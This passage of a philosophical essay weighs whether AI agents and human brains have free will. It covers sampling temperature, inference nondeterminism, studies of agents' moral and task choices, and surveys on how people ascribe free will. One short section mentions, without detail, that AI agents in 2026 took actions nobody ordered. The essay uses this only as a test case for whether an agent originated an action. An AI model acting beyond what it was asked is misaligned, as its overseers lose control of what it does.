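These results support the idea that ordinary computation can capture how a nervous system turns a taste into a movement. They are less relevant to choice, because a real fly's decision whether to eat, flee or mate depends on hunger, fear and memory, which the model doesn't represent. The model's behaviour is closer to a reflex, like that of McCarthy's frog.

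Even small nervous systems can be hard to simulate. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986, but they still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. In 2024 a team in Beijing published BAAIWorm, a model that linked 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body, which moved towards food in a zigzag. One difficulty is that a circuit's wiring limits what it can do but does not determine what it does. Shiu and colleagues mention that the worm's wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads through the animal, partly because its neurons also send chemical signals outside their synapses.

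In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos. Models trained on such recordings can predict how neurons will respond to videos the mouse has not seen. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 700,000 times as many as the fly model, and nobody can record all of them at once.

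### Whether anyone could obtain a model of a brain

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think this problem is permanent. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), they argue that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a human brain, and that machines will therefore never have general intelligence. They are materialists and do not claim that the brain has any uncomputable power. They say that the behaviour of a complex system may be computable once somebody knows its equations, parameters and starting conditions, but that nobody can find these out.

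Their main reason is that brains and their surroundings are "non-ergodic", which roughly means that averages over many cases can be a poor guide to what happens in one case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If four players start with £100 each and each gets a different one of the four possible two-round sequences, they end with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to about £110, but three of the four have lost money.

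Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A program that learns from past examples may fail on new ones if the process that produces them keeps changing. They think no amount of past data can capture human behaviour, because it keeps changing in this way.

This is a reasonable warning about models fitted to data, but non-ergodicity cannot be the whole obstacle, because the gamble is non-ergodic and anyone can simulate it in a few lines of code. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack the gamble's regularity. They may be right, but then the difficulty is finding out how brains work, and the fly model suggests that biologists can make progress on that. Shiu and colleagues built their model from the fly's anatomy rather than fitting it to the fly's past behaviour, and it correctly predicted responses that nobody had tested before.

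Researchers also do not know how much detail a model needs. It probably does not need the quantum state of every particle, as a simulation based on Deutsch's principle would, because neurons keep working while heat jostles their molecules and many of their synapses fail to respond. A simulation without such detail would soon diverge from the person it copied, just as two runs of 4x(1 − x) with slightly different starting numbers do. It might still behave as that person could have. The worm shows that a model can leave out too much, and researchers can learn which details matter only by experiment.

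Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one person's brain would not predict how an open, changing world will develop. This is true, but the person's own brain cannot predict that either, and the simulation would only have to respond to events as the person would.

At one point they write that processes nobody can model mathematically "are not computable". This confuses a practical limit with a limit in principle. Mathematicians do not know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose one program prints "yes" and another prints "no". One of them gives the right answer, so the answer is computable, although nobody knows which one is right. Similarly, some program might match everything a person's brain does even if no scientist could ever write it or recognise it.

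The parity argument depends only on the claim of principle, so Landgrebe and Smith could be right without weakening it. Nobody can obtain an exact model of a hurricane either, and this gives us no reason to think that hurricanes have free will.

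## What AI agents do and whether it counts as choice

An AI agent consists of a language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, and software that lets the model act, for example by running code or sending email. Engineers can record everything that happens in an agent during a decision, but nobody can do this for a human brain. If an agent chooses anything, the choice therefore happens in steps that an engineer could, in principle, inspect.

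### From probabilities to actions

A language model takes in text and calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A much simpler program turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. The rest of the agent's software looks for commands in the text, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input.

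Suppose an agent has read a letter and only three tokens could come next: "sign", "wait" and "refuse". The program divides each token's score by the temperature, a number the operator sets. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, then scales the three values to add up to 100%.

| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
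| wait | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| refuse | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts the probability of "sign" from 86.7% to 50.6% and makes the other two tokens more likely.

To pick a token, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.665 means "sign", one between 0.665 and 0.910 means "wait", and anything higher means "refuse". If the number is 0.72, the agent waits. At a temperature of 0.5, "sign" covers everything up to 0.867, so the same 0.72 makes the agent sign.

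These numbers usually come from a deterministic formula that starts from a value called the seed. The same seed produces the same series of numbers, so the same model, text, temperature and seed should always lead to the same action. At temperature zero, the program skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, so the seed should make no difference. Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. If they keep only the top two, the agent cannot refuse, whatever the seed.

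### Why identical questions get different answers

In practice, language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

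The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of such a large number. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The model then bases each later token on a different text, so the answers can diverge further.

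Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in answers to changes in how many people are using the service at once. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums, which can change the rounding in the calculations behind everybody's answers. Many engineers had blamed the order in which a chip's parallel processors happen to finish, but when the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was the same every time.

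The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two reproducible versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on this fix.

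A computer that always gives the same answer to the same request is therefore an idealisation of the services people use. The server is still deterministic in the sense that the same complete set of requests would produce the same answers. But a user sees only her own request, so she cannot trace why the answers vary, much like a physiologist who calls a neuron's unexplained variation "noise".

A model that gives 80 different answers to one question undermines the argument that computers lack free will because they always do the same thing. But the variation gives the model no more control over its answer. Another user's request for a cake recipe may change the answer from "Queens" to "New York City" without providing a reason to prefer either.

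The test also illustrates List's two levels of description. Several answers are possible given the user's request, but only one is possible given the state of the whole server. This may not reassure his critics, since the higher level allows several answers only because it leaves out facts the user cannot see. The test gives more support to his account of causal control. Changes in rounding altered the wording, but every answer still placed Feynman's birth in New York. The information stored in the model therefore explains that part of the answer better than the exact state of the chip does, although this does not show that the model believes it.

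### Four models and an imaginary mother

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) wanted to show that a deterministic system could have the kind of free will that Dennett described. She set the temperature to zero and relied on the idealisation that the prompt and the model would then fully determine the answers. She tested ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, which newer models have since replaced.

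Each model had to decide whether a self-driving car should hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. All four chose to kill the passenger. When Porter said that the passenger was the model's mother, all four chose to hit the pedestrians. Porter then asked how many pedestrians there would have to be for the model to choose to kill the passenger again. The answers ranged from 3 to 20, and rose to between 5 and 500 when the story included friends who pleaded with the model. When asked to review their decisions, all four models identified inconsistencies, and three disagreed with at least one of their decisions.

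Porter concluded that the models responded to reasons and aligned their choices with their values. The answers changed when the story changed in ways people would consider relevant. But a good test of responsiveness to reasons should also vary irrelevant details, such as the colour of the car, to see whether the answers stay the same. The models' ratings are also hard to interpret. On a scale from −100 to +100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the option of killing two pedestrians at −80 when the passenger was a stranger and +20 when she was its mother. Perhaps it counted her survival as a benefit, or perhaps it produced a number to suit the decision.

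Porter also reported that the models experienced "cognitive dissonance", discomfort at their own inconsistency. The prompt had asked them to reflect on any cognitive dissonance, so their use of the term is weak evidence that they felt anything. Language models don't have mothers, so the test shows at most how they reason about an invented case. An agent that acts over many steps and deals with the results provides a better test.

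### Martela's two agents

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some agents of this kind already have free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

Voyager uses the language model GPT-4. The model proposes a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, that suits what the character is carrying and what is nearby. It writes a short program to do the task, reads any error messages from the game, and revises the program. If the program works, Voyager saves it for later.

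Martela applied the same three conditions as List. ZME Science explains that, on his view, having alternatives requires internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that give the system several real options, but does not require escaping causality. Voyager seems to meet all three conditions: it has the goal of making a pickaxe, it could have gone fishing instead, and it looks for stone because of the task it has proposed. Martela concluded that we have to assume both agents have free will if we want to understand and predict what they do.

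Spitenik adds little evidence, because Martela could give a fictional drone whatever behaviour he liked. Voyager is more useful because its current task is a line of text, which an engineer can change to test whether the task controls what it does. She can replace "make a stone pickaxe" with "catch a fish", leave everything else alone, and see whether the character goes to the water, then repeat the test with different seeds. Nobody can replace one intention with another in a person's brain that precisely.

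But passing this test is not enough. A navigation program also changes its route when somebody changes the destination, and few people think it has free will. Martela must also claim that treating Voyager as a chooser explains its behaviour much better than any alternative. This is plausible, since a list of billions of multiplications would not tell anyone why the character went looking for stone. A critic could reply that the explanation works because, although Voyager proposes its own tasks, its builders chose its general aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

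Martela claims only that such agents have "functional" free will, meaning that we cannot understand their behaviour without assuming that they have goals, alternatives and control. Ethical Psychology (2025) describes the "physical" free will they may lack as the ability to alter physical causal chains. In an ordinary sense, a drone alters a causal chain whenever it changes course. If physical free will means making matter do something it would not do under the laws of physics alone, compatibilists and sceptics would say that people lack it too.

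List agrees with most of Martela's approach but rejects this distinction. He thinks free will is a property of agents, never of their physics, and worries that the distinction makes functional free will sound like an inferior kind. He also attributes free will to the whole system rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we say that a woman, not her brain, signed a letter. Voyager's whole system would include the saved programs as well as the language model.

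### Agents without a task

Voyager's builders gave it an aim. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested what agents do without one, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, with three runs of each. Each run had ten cycles, and the model ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, which it received at the start of the next. It could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, but it could not run programs or do anything else in the outside world. The prompt stated that the model had no external task and could do what it wanted.

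Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- **Producing something (7 runs).** One agent read up on how ants find food, then designed an algorithm that marked bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote code to test the algorithm and looked for mistakes in the code.
- **Experimenting on itself (4 runs).** One agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes instead, and then planned a less specific prediction.
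- **Philosophising about itself (7 runs).** One agent moved from the puzzle of whether a ship with all its planks replaced is the same ship to chaos theory and the feeling of choice.

The pattern depended on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were productive, and all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Grok 4, from xAI, produced a different pattern in each of its three runs, although Szeider had set its temperature to zero. Differences in rounding might have started the divergence between runs, and the operator's replies might have increased it. GPT-5 also ran at temperature zero and produced the same pattern every time, so the setting alone does not explain the difference between the two models.

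These results suggest that training gives a model something like a character, which shows when it has no assigned task. A compatibilist might see this consistency as a reason to count the agents' behaviour as choice, since people with settled interests also spend their free time in predictable ways. But each model was run only three times, and the agents did have some instructions. The prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was doing roughly what the prompt asked.

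The agents' remarks about freedom are even weaker evidence. The philosophical agent suggested that "we feel free because we're too complex to predict ourselves", which is close to Lloyd's account of why deciders feel free. But models learn from human writing, including a good deal about free will, and Szeider thinks this explains such remarks better than self-awareness does.

### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

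The strongest recent case against crediting language models with choice comes from the engineer Joseph Keshet. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
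3. An agent with these abilities has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither ability, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible for anything.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog whether or not anybody interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. If there is no dog, she has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty.

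Keshet supports the first step by comparing a man who deliberately deceives somebody with a man who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver expresses a commitment that he can defend or disown. Keshet supports the second step by pointing out that someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she has failed to.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Keshet says that a model learns statistical patterns in language, not what the words mean. The program then draws a token from a probability distribution, without endorsing the result. He thinks that models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the best still select by statistics or a scoring rule, without recognising anything as a reason. He adds that a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another,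 without any ability to reconcile the two.

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, and the luck objection supports him. But this does not show that the agent makes no choice. If it compares its options at all, it does so while calculating the scores, before the draw. At temperature zero there is no draw, and the model still has to score "sign" above "refuse" in order to sign. Keshet therefore needs his other reasons to rule out choice in that case.

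### The same premises applied to a brain

If a scientist described the woman who signs the letter only in terms of firing neurons and unreliable synapses, the description would not include letters, promises or reasons.

Keshet's first three steps would not exclude the woman, because they set out what an agent needs in order to be responsible without specifying what it must be made of. He also accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis and that free will does not require indeterminism. But elsewhere in the paper he defines free will as determining one's actions in a way "not reducible to external causation alone". If this means that earlier events outside her must not fully explain what she does, the definition would exclude her in a deterministic world.

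Several of his reasons for the fourth step would exclude her too:

- **The system only turns inputs into outputs according to probabilities.** A sufficiently detailed description of her neurons would say the same about her brain, if the brain is computable.
- **Its training rewarded prediction, not understanding.** Natural selection rewarded having descendants, not understanding, yet people came to understand things.
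- **Nothing in the calculation endorses the result.** No single neuron endorses her signature either. If she endorses it, she does so as a whole person, and a description of her neurons leaves that out.

In giving these reasons, Keshet infers that the system lacks a property because a low-level description of the system leaves that property out. If that inference is a mistake in the woman's case, it is also a mistake in the model's. Keshet would then need different evidence that the model lacks intrinsic intentionality, though the mistake would not show that the model has it.

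His claim that engineers do not use sampling during training is also incomplete. It is true of the stage at which a model learns to predict existing text, but Thinking Machines Lab describes a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Such a model has learned partly from the results of what it did, as Turing's child machine would have. Its training therefore rewarded more than predicting text, though this does not give its words meaning.

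Keshet's point about grounding is different, because it does not exclude the woman. A model that has learned only from text connects words with other words, whereas her neurons are connected to her eyes and hands, and she has seen dogs. Keshet accepts that some models also take in images and sound, but he cites studies in which they rely mostly on text and describe things that are not there. This is a real difference between current models and people, but it is one of degree, and engineers might reduce it. Searle would say that a camera only supplies more symbols, but that reply might exclude the woman again.

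The point about commitment also passes the test, because it concerns what a system does over time. A woman who breaks a promise may apologise, make amends, or trust herself less in future. Szeider's study provides some indirect support for Keshet. He asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). Grok's average rating was 1 when it continued from its own earlier runs, but 9.3 when it continued from runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as if they were its own. A system that adopts another system's history so easily does not seem to have a stable view of which actions are its own.

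People also make mistakes about their own choices. In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the time people failed to notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. But people who make this mistake about a photograph usually still know which promises are theirs to keep.

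Some agents have a limited form of the same ability. The one that predicted its own first action kept a record of the prediction, recognised that it had been wrong, and changed its method. Keshet claims that models cannot relate one output to another, but this example shows that at least those with a memory can. This is still less than commitment, because nothing suggests that the agent regarded the prediction as something it owed to anyone.

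Keshet also replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a model's states meaningful to it. But functionalists usually care about the causal roles of internal states, not just inputs and outputs, so this does not answer them. They could accept his account of commitment and say that a system would have commitments if its internal states played the right role in restraining it, correcting it and making it answerable to others. Whether any current model has such states is a question for research.

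Keshet and Martela disagree less than it may appear. Martela thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so he could accept that an agent with functional free will might not be responsible for what it does. But he thinks responsibility may in the future move from developers to the agents themselves, while Keshet thinks it stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

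### Actions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents took actions that nobody had ordered. This seems to contradict Lovelace's remark that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to perform. The actions also seem to be better evidence of origination than the surprises Turing described, because whether anybody ordered an action does not depend on how well an observer can calculate.

An agent can do something nobody ordered without originating the action, as a car does when its brakes fail. To find out whether the agent originated it, an engineer would need to know what produced it. If she has saved the agent's state, she can rerun it with many different random seeds. If the agent takes the action once in 1,000 runs, chance may be most of the explanation. If it takes the action in nearly every run but stops when she removes the goal that the action served, the goal was probably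 the cause. The second result would be better evidence that the action came from the agent, even though the action would be less surprising to anyone who had seen the earlier runs.

The goal may still have come from somebody else. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, argues that people start and supervise what AI systems do, so we should see these systems as collaborating with people rather than acting on their own. List replies that a system may exercise free will while working on a task even if it does nothing until somebody prompts it, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes. He thinks initiative comes in degrees. A drone that guards a coastline for months and deals with threats its designers did not foresee would have more initiative than a chatbot that answers one question.

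People also take initiative in pursuing goals that others have given them. For example, an employee whose manager tells her to win a contract might decide on her own to bribe an official.

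## What people say about free will in humans and machines

The parity argument starts from the claim that ordinary people deny free will to computers because fixed laws determine everything a computer does. Researchers can test this claim, usually by giving people a short story, called a vignette, about a person or a robot and asking whether the character acted freely.

### People in deterministic worlds

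In 2006 the American philosopher Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues found that most students attributed free will to humans in a deterministic world, which they should not do if they think determinism rules it out. In one vignette, a supercomputer uses the laws of nature to calculate, twenty years before Jeremy is born, exactly when he will rob a bank, and he robs it at that time. Of the students who read this, 76% said that Jeremy acted of his own free will. The figure was 68% when he saved a child instead and 79% when he went jogging. In another vignette, the universe starts again and again from the same conditions, and each time a woman steals the same necklace. In this case, 66% said that she stole it of her own free will.

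A year later the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe seemed to find the opposite. They described a Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything, including decisions, and a Universe B, in which human decisions are the one exception. They asked some students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. Other students read about a man in Universe A who burned down his house to kill his wife and children so that he could be with his secretary. In this group, 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

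Nichols and Knobe suggested that anger at the murderer distorts people's judgement, but a detailed case may instead show what people really think responsibility requires. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, returns to the problem with a less upsetting example, a woman who has a bagel for breakfast. He still asks about moral responsibility, though, and someone could think her choice was free without thinking it deserved praise or blame.

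Some of the disagreement may come from misunderstanding determinism. Suppose Louis decides to have French fries in a deterministic world. Earlier events caused his desire for fries, and that desire caused his decision. Some readers wrongly conclude that his desires made no difference to what he did. Researchers call this mistake bypassing, and people who make it tend to deny that Louis is free. Other readers make a mistake called intrusion. They assume that Louis could have chosen differently given the same past, although determinism rules this out, and they tend to say that he is free.

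The link between believing in bypassing and denying free will does not show which belief leads to the other. Someone who already thinks determinism destroys free will might agree that Louis's desires "make no difference" just to express that view.

Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, tried to deal with both mistakes. He gave 158 people, none with a degree in philosophy, stories about choosing lunch or deciding to marry, set in deterministic worlds and in worlds with chance. He stated in the stories that beliefs and desires cause decisions, and asked further questions to check for bypassing and intrusion. People who correctly understood determinism denied free will in the deterministic world but accepted it in a world with chance. Carstensen had expected people to find free will incompatible with both.

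Carstensen's second experiment compared people who think the mind is a separate, non-physical substance (dualists) with people who think everything is physical (physicalists). The groups seemed to differ at first only because the physicalists were more prone to bypassing. Once he corrected for this, both groups found free will incompatible with determinism, even though dualists might have been expected to worry less about a deterministic brain because they could say that the soul makes the decisions. He and three colleagues published the same conclusion in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2025.

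The main weakness of this work is that its conclusion depends on the participants who understood the stories, and they may not think like everyone else. Many participants also struggled with the idea of chance. In the deterministic story, given the same past, it "had to happen" that Louis would choose fries. This wording is accurate, but it may suggest that something forced him.

If Carstensen is right, people who deny free will to a computer because it is deterministic may not be using a double standard. They would deny it to a deterministic human too, but may not believe humans are deterministic. Over 90% of Nichols and Knobe's participants thought our universe is more like Universe B. Such people accept step 2 of the parity argument and reject step 3, usually without evidence about neurons. They also seem untroubled by the luck objection, since they think chance leaves room for free will.

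### Robots that act like people

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 people online about Sal, a machine that looks and acts just like a human being but has a computer instead of a brain. Some read that Sal feels pain, experiences emotions, sees colours and consciously deliberates, while others read that he does none of these things. Sal then notices that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it.

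Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious one, and whether he was honest made no difference. Ratings of whether Sal decided to do it and whether he deserved praise or blame followed the same pattern.

Most people therefore granted free will to a machine, provided that it was conscious. They do not seem to think that having a computer for a brain rules out free will. But the story never says that Sal is deterministic, and readers may have assumed that consciousness freed him from his program. An earlier experiment by Shepherd (2012) varied both determinism and consciousness. Determinism lowered people's ratings of free will, but consciousness had the larger effect.

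Shepherd also compared how consciousness and acting in character affect judgments of free will. He told 144 people about Jim, who has no conscious control over his left hand. Jim punches a man in the nose, with either his right hand or his left. When he used his right hand, the average rating of his free will was 5.80 if he was a violent man who valued fighting and 5.37 if he was a peaceful one. When he used his left, the ratings were 2.91 and 2.14. The low rating for the violent man may not count against the view that an act is free when it expresses the agent's own values, because the story also says that the hand sometimes does things Jim does not want it to do. Participants may therefore have thought that Jim did not really throw the punch.

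The story about Sal has a similar problem. The non-conscious Sal lacks pain, emotions, colour vision and conscious deliberation, so nobody can tell which of these mattered to participants. Some may have thought that he did not deliberate at all. More than a quarter of those who read about him also did not agree that it made sense to suppose a machine without consciousness could behave just like a human.

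### Guilt, pride and caring about the result

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to find out which part of consciousness people care about in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*. In their first study, 324 students at Georgia State University read about either robots or humans doing the same things, such as apologising for spilling water or standing in a supermarket for a minute choosing between two cereals. The students granted much more free will to the humans, although the only way to tell the two apart was to look inside them. The robots' ratings were near the middle of the scale, which suggests that the students were unsure about them.

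Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that the robots were programmed in advance with all the information they would ever need. Which version they read made no detectable difference. If people deny machines free will because machines only follow their programs, the students should have been more willing to attribute it to the robots that learned. However, Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may think of all robots as fully programmed, and that a few sentences in a story may not change this.

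In a second study, 278 students read either that the robots had conscious experiences or that they only appeared to. The students attributed slightly more free will to the conscious robots. The difference was about 0.3 points on a 7-point scale and only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). Shepherd found a difference of 2 points on a 6-point scale, perhaps because his story said that the non-conscious machine did not consciously deliberate, whereas the story in this study said only that the robots had no experiences.

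The researchers then looked for what connected consciousness with free will. Students who read that the robots were conscious were more likely to think that the robots had:

- **sensations**, such as experiencing the smell of food;
- **basic emotions**, such as fear and sadness;
- **emotions about how people treat each other**, such as guilt, shame and pride.

Both kinds of emotion predicted how much free will a student attributed to the robots, but sensations did not. When the researchers took these ratings into account, the effect of describing the robots as conscious fell from 0.31 to almost zero. They concluded that people see an agent as free partly because its choices matter to it. A robot that could never feel regret or satisfaction might compare its options but would not care which one it got.

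This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the researchers varied whether the robots were conscious, not whether they had emotions. A student who thinks of robots as similar to people might rate them highly for both guilt and free will, without either judgement causing the other. It would be better to tell some participants that the robots feel guilt but have no sensations, and others the reverse.

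*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* uses Shepherd's findings and the students' answers against List, who denies that free will requires consciousness. It cites Shepherd to claim that people grant free will to robots only if they presume that the robots are conscious. Most of Shepherd's participants answered this way, but the students' ratings of conscious and non-conscious robots differed by only about 0.3 points. The paper also argues that a system without guilt or pride cannot be responsible for anything. The students' answers do not clearly support this, since they held the conscious robots no more responsible than the non-conscious ones.

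Research on moral judgement is also divided about how much feelings matter. Psychologists often distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people judge a machine more like a human when it seems to have more agency, but not when it seems to have more experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), by contrast, emphasises the importance of perceived experience in moral judgements about AI.

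### Self-driving cars and chatbots

For *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) had 25 volunteers in Spain read about John, who is sitting in a self-driving car without touching the steering wheel. They answered yes or no to the question "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" They also read a version in which John touches the wheel, and said whether John acted freely. They attributed free will to John more readily than to the car. But 25 people are far too few to represent the public, and some may have taken "freely" to mean only that nobody was interfering.

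*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots apologise for mistakes, asked people how much control and responsibility chatbots have over what they do, and why. The most common explanation, which about 39% gave, was that chatbots are simply programmed code. One participant wrote that a chatbot "only does what it is coded to do".

This is good evidence that many people do give the reason that the parity argument is directed against. However, the question was about control and responsibility and did not mention free will. The evidence also does not show whether the same people would accept an equivalent reason for denying that humans have control. "Coded" is a poor description of a language model, which learns its rules in training. Some participants might change their minds if they knew this, though the students who read about learning robots did not judge the robots more generously.

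### What philosophers think

Most philosophers disagree with Carstensen's participants about determinism. In a 2020 survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023, about 59% of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, about 19% libertarianism, and 11% the view that there is no free will. In their 2009 survey the figures were 59%, 14% and 12%. Only about a quarter of the philosophers invited in 2020 took part, and they may not be typical.

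Compatibilists cannot distinguish humans from machines by determinism alone, so most of these philosophers would need to find another difference, and many might choose consciousness. In the same survey, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems were conscious, and 39% the view that some future ones would be. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the first figure may be out of date.

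### What the answers can settle

Surveys can help show what the ordinary concept of free will requires and whether people apply it consistently to humans and machines. But unequal ratings do not prove a double standard. The students who granted humans more free will than robots may have thought that the robots had no feelings, which would be a real difference. They would have a double standard if they denied the robots free will for being deterministic but granted it to humans they believed to be equally deterministic.

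Researchers could test this by telling the same story in four versions, with either a human or a robot in a world with or without chance. If determinism lowered the ratings of both by the same amount, people would be applying it equally to humans and robots. If people rated the human high and the robot low in both worlds, determinism would not be their real reason for treating the two differently. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

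Surveys can show what people mean by free will, but not whether anyone has it. Everybody could agree that a witch must have magical powers even if there were no witches. If the ordinary concept of free will requires decisions that the past does not determine, only evidence about brains and physics could show whether people make such decisions. Philosophers may also have good reasons to revise the concept, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.

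Opinions would matter more if free will depended on how an agent appears to normal observers, as Proudfoot proposes. Her normal observer does not know how the machine works inside, which rules out people who have just read a description of a robot's inner life. But these people's answers still raise a problem for her comparison of free will to colour. The two versions of Sal look and behave exactly alike, but people attributed free will to only one. They seem to think that free will, unlike the redness of a tomato, depends on what is going on inside.

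Her account also requires observers' responses to be fairly stable. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants watched less than five minutes of video about language models before rating the models' mental capacities. Presenting the models as companions affected which capacities participants attributed to them, although the models were the same. If free will depended on such responses, a short video might give a machine free will or take it away. Proudfoot could answer that someone who has just watched a persuasive video is not a normal observer. But many people have grown up with films about friendly or murderous robots, so it is hard to say who counts as a normal observer.
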